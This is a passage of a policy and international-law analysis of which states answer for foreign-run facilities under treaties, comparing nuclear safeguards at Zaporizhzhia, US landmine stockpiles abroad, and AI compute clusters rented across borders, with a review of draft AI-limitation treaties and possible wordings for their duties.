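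Daily dealings with Russia may be affecting the IAEA's language. Bellona observes that the agency's regular public updates have not explicitly identified Zaporizhzhia as a Ukrainian facility since March 2026. The agency's formal report to the Board in June still identified the plant as Ukrainian and cited the General Assembly resolution. The legal position seems unchanged, though Ukraine has reason to watch the wording.

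A smaller version of the dispute began in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. A university in Sevastopol has a research reactor, which Russia treats as its own, but the UN General Assembly called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. The reactor remains under Ukraine's safeguards agreement if the IAEA's reasoning at Zaporizhzhia also applies here, but an inspector would need Russia's cooperation to reach it.

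### American mines on allied soil

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. Article 4, quoted in Landmine Monitor's *Global stockpiles of antipersonnel mines*, requires each party to destroy within four years all stockpiled mines that it "owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The words "jurisdiction or control" extend the duty to mines that belong to someone else. The United States never joined the convention, so it was not bound to destroy the mines it owned. Any duty to deal with American mines in allied countries therefore fell on the host state.

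Human Rights Watch wrote in 2000 that the United States was storing mines, or had stored them, in seven countries that had joined the convention. It also prepared Landmine Monitor's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002), whose figures for the five countries where mines remained add up to about 371,000. The United States had already removed its mines from the other two, Italy and Spain.

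| Host state | American mines | Host's position by February 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 | The United States had to remove them by 1 March 2003 |
| Japan | 115,000 | Not under Japan's jurisdiction or control |
| Germany | 112,000 | Not under Germany's jurisdiction or control |
| Qatar | 11,000 | No comment |
| United Kingdom, at Diego Garcia | 10,000 | Not under British jurisdiction or control |

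Norway's bilateral agreement with the United States set a deadline for removing the American mines. The date was also Norway's own deadline under Article 4, which suggests that Norway thought the convention might cover those mines, though it may equally have wanted to avoid an argument it could lose. Norway could negotiate over what a foreign army kept on its soil, so it did not need to seize a depot or prove who controlled it. But the agreement required only that the mines leave Norway, whereas Article 4 requires parties to destroy mines or ensure their destruction. Norway had not disclosed how far the removal had progressed.

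Britain maintained that the American stocks "do not fall under our national jurisdiction or control". It added that it had fully complied for stocks under its "jurisdiction *and* control". Article 4 requires only one of the two, so changing "or" to "and" would narrow the duty considerably. The change was probably loose drafting, since Britain had just denied having either.

The statement gave no reasons, but a host state could argue from the wording. Article 4 does not mention territory, so the presence of mines on German soil does not by itself mean that Germany had to destroy them. Agreements on foreign bases commonly protect a visiting army's property from search and seizure. If German officials could not enter an American depot and destroy what was in it, Germany arguably lacked control, and its jurisdiction was limited too. The International Law Commission's exception for foreign ships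 in innocent passage is a parallel case.

This answers the question of control better than the question of jurisdiction, because a base remains part of the host's territory, which the Commission treated as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The host itself agreed to most of the limits on its power over the base. If those limits excused the host, a government could join a disarmament treaty, promise an ally not to enter the ally's depots, and then cite that promise as the reason it has no duty to act. Norway's agreement is good evidence that a host could do more.

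Britain had a stronger case than Germany or Japan, at least while the mines stayed aboard American supply ships at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island that Britain governed and the United States used as a base. A foreign government's military ship is immune from the coastal state's enforcement even in port. Landmine Monitor asked what Britain would say if American forces brought the mines ashore and loaded them onto aircraft bound for Afghanistan. Britain would then have had to rely on the Americans' control of the base instead of the ships' immunity.

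The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the middle position that a party which let anyone stockpile mines on its territory violated the spirit of the convention, but violated its letter only if the mines were under that party's jurisdiction or control. The campaign thus accepted that the clause might not cover every foreign depot.

Opponents of transit had a better argument in Article 1, which forbids parties to assist anyone in doing what the convention bans. A host that knowingly lets mines cross its territory on their way to a battlefield may be assisting their use, whoever controls them. By early 2002, thirteen parties, including France, Italy and South Africa, had said that the convention prohibited such transit, and the International Committee of the Red Cross agreed. Canada, Germany, Japan and Norway thought it was permitted, although Norway took a strict view of storage.

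Transit was a practical concern. In 1999, American army engineers took mines to Albania to support operations in Kosovo. Most of the army units in that deployment came from bases in Germany, which was already a party to the convention, though the mines may not have come from there. According to Landmine Monitor, 44 parties, including Germany, Japan, Norway, Qatar and Britain, later declared that they would not take part in planning or carrying out mine use in joint operations. They accepted limits on their own conduct but did not accept responsibility for American stocks.

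Host states may face these questions again. A US Defense Department memo of December 2025 lets American commanders use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, according to a brief by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2022, since updated).

### Why a licensed commercial site is different

Ukraine and Germany each lacked control over a site on their own soil, but Ukraine insisted that Zaporizhzhia remained its own for treaty purposes, while Germany denied any duty over the American mines. Their interests help explain the difference. Responsibility for Zaporizhzhia supported Ukraine's claim to the land, whereas responsibility for the mines would have obliged Germany to confront an ally. The treaties also differ, since the safeguards formula mentions territory and Article 4 does not.

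Institutions made a difference too. The IAEA had to decide whose agreement to work under, and its members could vote on it. The Mine Ban Convention has no standing inspectorate, so each host could interpret its duty for itself. A state's statement that it is not responsible for a foreign depot is therefore weaker evidence of the law than a practice an inspectorate has followed for years.

Neither kind of case closely resembles a factory or data centre that a foreign company runs with the host's permission. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found no precedent for what happened at Zaporizhzhia, where a nuclear power plant was occupied and then annexed. The rule that states must not recognise the taking of territory by force also supports the IAEA's reliance on title. That rule does not apply to a company's lease, because the lease does not challenge the host's title.

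Akkuyu is the better comparison with Zaporizhzhia, and Rosatom is involved at both plants. The Ukrainian regulator cannot enforce its licence at Zaporizhzhia because Russian soldiers hold the site. Rosatom has a majority stake in Akkuyu, but the plant remains under Turkey's power because Rosatom's project company needs Turkish licences and Turkish officials can enter the plant or order it to stop.

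The comparison with military bases fails for a similar reason. Germany could point to the protections it had granted another state's armed forces, but a private company running a site abroad normally has none. The host can inspect the company's premises, fine it, withdraw its licence and cut off its electricity, so it cannot plausibly claim that the site is outside its control, even if it does not understand the work done there. The host's position would be closer to Germany's only if it had agreed to keep its own officials out, for instance by letting the company build inside a foreign base. Even then, it could have insisted on conditions beforehand, as Norway did with the mines.

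## Which states would answer for an AI cluster run from abroad?

The place test usually makes clear which state answers for a licensed factory. An AI cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to work as one computer, is harder to assign to a state. One company may own the building, another may run the chips and a third may decide what they compute, and all three may come from different countries.

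Foreign-run computing is common. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveyed nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the providers' 225 cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) had AI chips. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training models. Nine providers can have at most nine home countries, so at least 15 of those 24 countries relied entirely on foreign companies for the training capacity in the survey.

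The survey counts regions rather than chips, and probably leaves out smaller firms. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often a foreign state would have legal authority over the operator. They concluded that the United States could use operators to regulate computing power already installed abroad, which export controls on new shipments cannot easily do. For other countries, their results suggest that a data centre at home does not guarantee independence if a foreign company runs it.

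### Narvik: a British operator and American customers

In July 2025, the American developer OpenAI announced a data center campus near Narvik, in northern Norway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the British company Nscale would design and build it, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker each expected to own half of the site. They aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026.

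Much of that plan has changed. Nscale absorbed the joint venture and now owns the site, with Aker as its largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* OpenAI never reached an agreement with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, adding to an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. The rental will start in 2027, and OpenAI is to get its computing power at Narvik through Microsoft. That may be why *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still described OpenAI as the customer in September.

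The campus is still growing. Fenstad reports that a Norwegian contractor has started work on three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts and plans to finish in 2027. Nscale has formed a joint venture with a regional energy group, Nordkraft, to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

Nscale is therefore the landowner, the chip owner and the main operator. Microsoft is the tenant, but OpenAI may be the one deciding what runs on the chips. Both are American, so a nationality test gives the same answer for either. If Microsoft passed the capacity on to a French developer instead, the treaty would have to specify whether "tenant" meant the company that signed the lease or the one that used the chips.

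### Johor: a Malaysian building and a Chinese customer

Since 2022, US export controls have stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips directly, and many have rented them in South-east Asia instead. The best-documented case is in the Malaysian state of Johor, at a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba.

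*New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, on the Malaysian news site Lowyat.NET, describes the reported arrangement. Alibaba would promise to become Megaspeed's customer, and Megaspeed would use that promise to raise money from investors, buy the chips and pay a company such as YTL to house them. Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely, with the data travelling by cable through Singapore to China. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips over several years.

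YTL denies that its data centres helped transfer chips to Chinese customers, calling the reports "completely untrue" and saying it provides only space, power, cooling and connectivity (Malaysiakini, *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*). This denial does not really contradict the account of remote use, in which the chips stayed in Malaysia and another company ran them.

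Company records support a close financial link between Speedmatrix and Alibaba. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, as security for its obligations under a contract. The pledge was still in force in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). If the equipment includes the Johor chips, a default could give Apex a claim to them without the chips being moved. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Reuters also reviewed records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025, including billions in refundable deposits from Apex and agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

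The arrangement now appears to be ending. On 24 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency then advised every data centre operator in the country not to host, serve or lease space to them, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). By 3 December, the data centre company DayOne had decided to end Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease within 90 days, according to *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026). Another company, Bridge, had removed Megaspeed in February.

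Like Alibaba, the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sought to use chips in Malaysia. In early 2026, it was planning to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips there. A cloud company called Aolani would formally own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It said that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. If that is right, a test based on ownership would not cover ByteDance even if it used every chip.

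### The four tests at both sites

| Test | Narvik | Johor, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Place test | Norway | Malaysia |
| Ownership test | No state, because private companies own the chips | No state, for the same reason |
| Nationality test, applied to the operator | United Kingdom, for Nscale | Malaysia, for Speedmatrix, or Singapore if the treaty looks to the parent company |
| Nationality test, applied to the tenant | United States | China if the treaty looks to Alibaba's headquarters, but possibly Singapore or the Cayman Islands if it looks to where a company was formed |
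| State-link test | Possibly Norway, whose export credit agency helped to finance the site | No state, on the published facts |

The place test is the easiest to apply because Norway and Malaysia can each send officials to the site without first tracing a chain of shareholders. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That information would let Malaysia declare how many chips it hosts, but not what they are being used for.

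A nationality test based on where a company was formed would give odd results in Johor. Apex was formed in Singapore, while Alibaba's ultimate parent company was formed in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Applied strictly, the test could make Britain responsible for what a Chinese company does with chips in Malaysia. A test based on the headquarters of the ultimate parent would avoid this result. It would also stop a company from avoiding a treaty's obligations by using a foreign subsidiary, a gap that the Chemical Weapons Convention left open.

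It is also hard to say who the "operator" is. YTL runs the building in Johor, but Speedmatrix reportedly ran the chips. YTL could accurately declare the power supply and the number of racks, but it may not know who is logged in. Speedmatrix would know its customer, but perhaps not which model the customer was training. A treaty that required "the operator" to report training runs might therefore assign that duty to a company that lacks the necessary information.

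Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in new financing for the Narvik campus from five lenders, including Export Finance Norway, a state agency. If a loan counts as funding, Norway has a link to the campus under the state-link test. But the money pays for construction, and Norway could hardly be said to fund every model that OpenAI might train there. The link makes little difference at Narvik, because Norway already answers for the site under the place test, but it would matter if the agency financed a cluster in another country.

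### How a cluster differs from a chemical plant

A foreign chemical company needs people at the plant to handle its materials, and the host state can question them. The staff of a rented data centre may do no more than replace faulty parts while the tenant's engineers work from another country, so questioning the staff might reveal very little.

Remote work could also help a treaty apply to the tenant. Suppose an AI treaty required each party to ban "starting or directing" certain training runs on its territory. An engineer who directed such a run from State D would be acting on D's territory, even if the chips were in State B. D would have to stop her under an ordinary territorial rule, without having to regulate its nationals abroad. A clause about places containing chips would not have this effect.

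Operators can also move a job between sites or spread it over several, and only data has to cross a border. A chemical company that divides production between two countries has to ship something between them, and customs officers may find it. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips deals with computing across several sites by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

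The rule's threshold equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. A provider might offer a Chinese customer 500 such chips in Malaysia and another 500 in Thailand. Each site would be below the threshold, but the two would exceed it if linked. The United States can add them together because its rule is based on the chips and the customer. Under a treaty based only on place, Malaysia and Thailand would each see 500 chips and might have no reason to share information.

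Finally, a trained model can leave the country without a visible shipment. It consists of files containing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 27 minutes, whereas a large shipment of nuclear material normally requires two weeks' notice.

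Nuclear accounting would not work for the model files, because copying a model leaves the original in place and so doesn't create the shortfall that reveals when someone has removed plutonium. An agreement could still count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel, since chips are physical objects in known buildings, but it would need other evidence about training runs and models.

### Counting the same chips under different tests

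In this invented example, companies from State A run 400,000 AI chips at home, 150,000 in State B and 50,000 in State C. These 600,000 chips are the only ones in the example. A, B and D are parties to a treaty that requires each state to declare its chips, but C is not. A developer from D rents 60,000 of the chips in B, and companies from A use all the others.

Under the place test, A declares 400,000 chips and B declares 150,000. D declares nothing because it has no chips on its soil, and C has no duty to declare. The declarations total 550,000 and miss the 50,000 chips in C.

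If the treaty uses the operator's nationality, A declares all 600,000 and the other two parties declare none. If it uses the tenant's nationality, D declares the 60,000 that its developer rents and A declares the other 540,000, so the total is correct under either rule.

| Rule in the treaty | A declares | B declares | D declares | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place test | 400,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 550,000 | Misses 50,000 |
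| Nationality of operators | 600,000 | 0 | 0 | 600,000 | None |
| Nationality of tenants | 540,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 600,000 | None |
| Place and operators together | 600,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 750,000 | Counts 150,000 twice |
| All three together | 600,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 | 810,000 | Counts 90,000 twice and 60,000 three times |

The two nationality tests would work less well in practice than they do in the table. A could order its companies to report their chips in C, but it could not let inspectors into C to check the figure. The operator test would also fail if A's companies ran their foreign chips through local subsidiaries and the treaty assigned nationality only by where each company was formed. The chips in B would then belong to B's companies and those in C to C's companies, so the declarations would again total 550,000 and omit the same 50,000.

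The result of the tenant test depends heavily on who is renting. If a developer from C took over 20,000 of the chips that A's companies use in B, A would declare 520,000 and D would still declare 60,000. The declarations would miss those 20,000 chips even though they are in a party's territory and a party's company operates them. Leases can also change much faster than buildings, so a yearly declaration of tenants could soon be out of date.

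Counting chips twice can help inspectors. If A and B both list the 150,000 chips in B, with serial numbers and addresses, inspectors can compare the lists and ask about any differences. Double counting becomes a problem if inspectors simply add up the totals, or if the treaty limits how many chips each state may have. Suppose the limit is 500,000 per party. A complies under the place test (400,000 chips) but exceeds the limit under the operator test (600,000) and the tenant test (540,000). A state could therefore support whichever test left more room for its own companies.

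None of these totals shows whether a particular training run is allowed. Suppose the treaty also bans runs on more than 50,000 chips, and D's developer uses all 60,000 chips it rents in B. B has truthfully declared 150,000 chips, but the declaration does not mention the run. If the developer instead replaces 20,000 of its chips in B with 20,000 rented in C and links the two groups, B sees a permitted run on 40,000 chips, and C does not have to report anything. D could learn about the whole run from its own developer. A, whose companies operate both sites, might also learn about it, but only if it required them to report linked jobs as well as chips.

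### Are US export licences a form of control?

Nvidia and the other leading designers of AI chips are American, and the United States regulates what happens to many of their chips abroad. If that power counts as "control" under a treaty, the United States might have to answer for clusters for which American companies only supplied the chips.

The rule of November 2026 is the strongest basis so far for that argument. The Commerce Department's export control office says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). It requires a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than the threshold amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau or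 another country under a US arms embargo. Systems used only to recommend commercial products, services or content are exempt.

The requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data centre starts serving one of these customers above the threshold with chips it already has, its owner or operator must get US authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already providing this service have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement with a different exception.

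Anyone who calls this control could point to its effects in Malaysia. The host state told its data centres to shut out the blacklisted companies, and DayOne acted within days. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026) quotes a person who had managed a data centre project in Malaysia as saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". Few home states have that much influence over plants their own companies run abroad.

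The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them some further support, since the United States cited export licences in 1968 as an example of control over private nuclear work. A supplier that can make its licence depend on inspections also has a practical way to see that safeguards are applied, as Fisher expected a controlling state to do.

But the power to refuse a chip, or to forbid one use of it, is much narrower than the power to run a cluster. The Commerce Department does not choose which model a tenant trains, and its officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent. Most of what it knows comes from companies, whereas an authority that controlled the site could inspect it directly. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to assume that the use is prohibited if a data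 centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers.

The penalty for data centres that carry on without a licence also suggests that US power over them is limited. Under the rule, they may "face future export restrictions". This could ruin a company that needs new chips every few years, but the chips it already has would continue to work. The argument that the US controls these data centres would be stronger if its government could switch the chips off remotely.

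American lawyers are not sure that the Commerce Department had the legal authority to issue the whole rule. The department had advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The department now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of that claim. Under the Namibia opinion, these doubts matter less for control than for jurisdiction.

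Treating export licences as control would also make the term too broad. The United States would control most of the world's advanced AI clusters, including those used by its rivals. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and the Netherlands, which licenses exports of chipmaking machines, could be said to control many of the same clusters. Under Foster's 1967 standard of clear control or complete domination, none of these links would count as control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also puts the supplier's duty in a separate paragraph, Article III(2). That paragraph would have been largely unnecessary for suppliers without nuclear weapons if supplying a plant meant controlling it.

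"Jurisdiction" better describes what the United States is claiming, which is legal authority over a foreign company's use of a foreign data centre because the chips are American or depend on American technology. European governments rejected a similar American claim during the 1982 pipeline dispute. Malaysia has cooperated so far, but this is weak evidence that it accepts the legal claim, because countries that tolerate evasion could, according to The Vanguard USA, face import restrictions and blacklisting of companies.

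Under a treaty covering "activities under its jurisdiction", it would be awkward for the United States to claim authority over a training run in Johor and then deny any duty to prevent it. Malaysia could reply with the International Law Commission's view that territorial jurisdiction should prevail. That would give Malaysia the main responsibility, but it would not necessarily excuse the United States from using the powers it claims.

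Granting a licence could make the United States answerable for an AI cluster abroad. An AI treaty could borrow the words "specifically authorized" from the Additional Protocol's rule on reporting research. If the United States then licensed a data centre in Johor to provide 5,000 chips to a named Chinese developer, it would arguably have specifically authorised that use and would have to report it, even though the building was Malaysian, the tenant was Chinese and no American company ran the site.

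## How could an AI agreement word its duties for clusters abroad?

Most published proposals for limits on AI make each state responsible for what happens in its "jurisdiction", but the most detailed draft does not define the word. It is therefore unclear whether a state has any duty regarding its companies' clusters abroad. The proposals deal with non-parties mainly by restricting trade.

### The fullest draft treaty

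Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The aim is to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and requires parties to report runs above 10²² FLOP before they start. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility, under monitoring coordinated by a new Coalition Technical Body.

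Three articles set the geographical scope of these duties, and their wording differs:

- Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions".
- Under Article IV, a party must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry out a banned training run, and must report the smaller runs of such entities.
- Under Article V, a party must ensure that all large clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities.

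Article V's duties depend on where the chips are, while Article IV's depend on who does the training. If a company based in State A trains a model in State C, it is arguably still an entity within A's jurisdiction, so A would have to forbid a banned run there but would not have to declare the chips. Article I supports a narrower reading of "jurisdiction", because it also refers to "non-Party states and jurisdictions", where "jurisdictions" must mean places. None of the draft's 20 definitions settles which reading is correct, and the scope clauses do not mention subsidiaries.

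The notes to Article VIII, on research, discuss a closer case, in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. The article forbids parties to assist prohibited research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising" and several other acts. Scher and colleagues explain that they listed the acts separately so that each state would answer for its part of a divided project. This is a good solution for research because no state has to regulate the whole project. But the list covers only prohibited research, such as work on training methods that need far less computing power, and not the ownership of clusters or an oversized training run that uses ordinary methods.

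When the coalition's Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. The developer's home state does not have to help, but it may be able to prevent the inspection. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of a Norwegian data centre that an American developer was using.

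In non-parties, the draft relies first on cutting off supplies. Parties would normally refuse to sell or transfer AI chips to non-parties or to "entities outside a Party State". That would probably stop A's company from sending more chips to its own site in C, but no article expressly requires the company to shut down the chips already there. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that Article I does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on non-signatories, only to assist or not obstruct reasonable measures against them.

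Article XII goes much further, letting a party seize or destroy AI hardware in a non-party to stop superintelligence from being built. A party may do this if sanctions and similar measures fail, or in an emergency. The draft would let a party bomb a data centre in C without expressly requiring A to order its own company to shut the centre down. Clearly requiring the home state to act would add a much milder step to try first.

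### Certification, verification and the proposals of 2026

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would check whether a state's regulation of AI met international standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation.

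The certificate would depend on the host's rules for clusters on its soil. The home state would have no separate duty to supervise its companies' clusters abroad and would have to use its trade policy instead. According to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, one standard would require certified states to ban imports of goods that integrate AI systems from uncertified jurisdictions. Another could ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A company that trained a model in an uncertified state might then be unable to sell products containing it at home.

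The import ban depends on where an AI system comes from, which is hard to determine if engineers in State A train a model in State C and it is then copied to servers in State B. The ban would also have little effect on a company that used the model only for its own research. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, assesses how states could check one another's compliance with several kinds of agreement. It is not a draft treaty, so it does not impose a duty on home states. In its main scheme, the state proving its compliance has a data centre with special monitoring equipment, presumably on its own territory, and a second data centre on neutral ground checks the results. If a company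 from A runs the first data centre in B for a developer from D, a treaty would have to specify which of the three states must prove compliance. B can admit the people who install and inspect the equipment, but D's developer has the data.

The scheme needs the inspected state to cooperate. If a cluster is in a state that has not joined the agreement, other states would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence, which can reveal a large building and its power supply but give little reliable information about the computing inside.

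Newer work has concentrated on other parts of the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical controls on chips, describes a possible treaty body with "inspection authority across signatory states", which would not extend to a signatory's companies outside those states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) covers what such agreements should aim for and how states leave them. Withdrawal also affects foreign clusters, because when a host state withdraws, every cluster on its soil ends up in a non-party state. Under MIRI's draft, a withdrawing state would have to give up or disable all large clusters on its territory, whoever owns them.

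### Five possible wordings

In the chip-counting example, companies from State A ran 400,000 chips at home, 150,000 in State B and 50,000 in State C. C was the only state outside the treaty, and the place test missed the chips there. Each of the other four wordings below is meant to cover something the place test leaves out.

| Wording | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
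| Place test alone | Every cluster on a party's soil has a state that must declare it and admit inspectors | Clusters in non-parties, and runs split between countries | The host has to supervise foreign companies' sites |
| Place test plus a nationality test for companies and the subsidiaries they control | Clusters that parties' companies run in non-parties | Minority stakes, and companies from non-parties | Two states regulate the same site |
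| State-link test | Government projects placed in another country | Private projects with no link to a state | Governments must disclose their own contracts, some of them secret |
| Reporting by the tenant's state | Runs that one developer spreads over several sites | Tenants from non-parties, and tenants hidden behind resellers | Frequent reports about customers and their work |
| Ban on supplying or running large clusters in non-parties | Clusters in non-parties that depend on parties' chips or companies | Clusters that a non-party builds and runs by itself | Lost business, and less computing for harmless uses in non-parties |

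The place test alone would be enough if almost every state joined, except for training runs split between countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. If they are right, few states would eventually remain outside the agreement, but more would be outside it in the first years, when companies would have most reason to move. Split runs would be a problem even with full membership. If developers can train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues deliberately assume, each host might see only a small part of a banned run.

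Adding a nationality test would cover the 50,000 chips in C if the treaty defines when a company controls a subsidiary. Owning more than half the shares is the simplest definition, but it would have covered neither partner in the original 50/50 plan for Narvik, so the treaty should also cover joint control. The test would still not cover a customer that only rents the chips, as ByteDance reportedly planned to do in Malaysia. Companies could also respond by selling a majority stake to a local partner or moving their headquarters to a non-party. A treaty could make the duty continue for a few years after such a change, though the home state would have less power over the company by then.

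A state-link test would stop a government from placing a forbidden project in another country's data centre. The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements uses this kind of test to define the research a state must report. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI similarly applies to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf". For training runs, the word "funded" would need a limit, so that a construction loan like Norway's at Narvik did not count. The treaty could count only money for a specific run or for computing power reserved for the state.

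This test is hard to apply because the evidence is in the government's own files, and a government that hid a military training run abroad would be unlikely to report the contract. The test is still useful, because a leaked contract would show a breach without anyone having to prove who directed the engineers. On its own, though, it would miss most commercial AI development.

A reporting duty on the tenant's state would cover a run split between B and C, because D could require its developer to report the whole run. For this to work, "tenant" has to mean the company that decides what runs on the chips, even if it rents them through a reseller, as OpenAI is to do at Narvik. Each reseller would have to identify its customer to the company it rents from, so that the operator's records could be checked against the tenant's.

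The last option is to keep large clusters out of non-parties. MIRI's draft restricts supply, but a complete ban would also have to cover companies that already run clusters there. It would have to stop them from selling the clusters to local buyers, because the chips would then stay in the non-party with no link to any party. The companies would need time to ship the chips home or destroy them, and the host country might seize the chips first.

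A milder version would allow supply if the host accepted inspections at the site, as Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear exports. The host would not have to join the treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Under their draft, customers from non-parties could also remotely rent monitored chips in party states. That would reduce the burden of a ban on hospitals and universities in C, although parties could end remote access too, according to the draft's notes.

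### Dividing the work between host and home state

A treaty could divide the duties among several states, because no single wording gives one state both access to the building and knowledge of how the cluster is used. The host would declare every large cluster on its soil and admit inspectors. The operator's home state would supply records of who owns the chips and who rents them, and the tenant's home state would report large training runs. A state could have more than one of these roles.

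The home state's records would be most useful to inspectors when those records differed from the host's. Suppose that A's companies list the serial numbers of 150,000 chips in B, but B declares only 140,000 of them. Inspectors would know which 10,000 chips to look for and could ask B to let them into the relevant halls. B might have made a mistake, or a company might have moved the chips without telling B.

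Each chip should be counted only once. If a chip is in a party's territory, the host's declaration counts, and the home state's list serves only as a check. If it is in a non-party's territory, the home state's declaration counts, because the host makes none. In the example, A would contribute 450,000 chips (400,000 at home and 50,000 in C) and B would contribute 150,000. A's second list of the chips in B and D's report on the 60,000 that its developer rents there would add nothing, so the sum would be 600,000, the correct total.

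The figure for C would be less reliable than the others, since inspectors could not visit. They could compare it with the chipmakers' sales records and with satellite images of the site. MIRI's draft would help, because it provides for tracking new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Chips sold before the treaty began would be harder to trace.

This rule gives a correct total but does not settle how to apply a limit on each state's chips. If the limit were 500,000, A would comply with a count of 450,000 even though its companies ran 600,000. A could stay under the limit indefinitely by building in other parties' territory. Negotiators who cared about the balance of power between states would need a second rule for limits, perhaps one that counted each chip toward the limit of the operator's home state. Hosts with few AI companies of their own would probably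 support this, because foreign clusters would not count toward their limits.

Records also have to be updated as fast as the market changes. MIRI's draft requires an updated register of clusters every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. That is reasonable for hardware, but a tenant can finish a training run between two updates, so large runs would have to be reported before they start.

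### A sample clause

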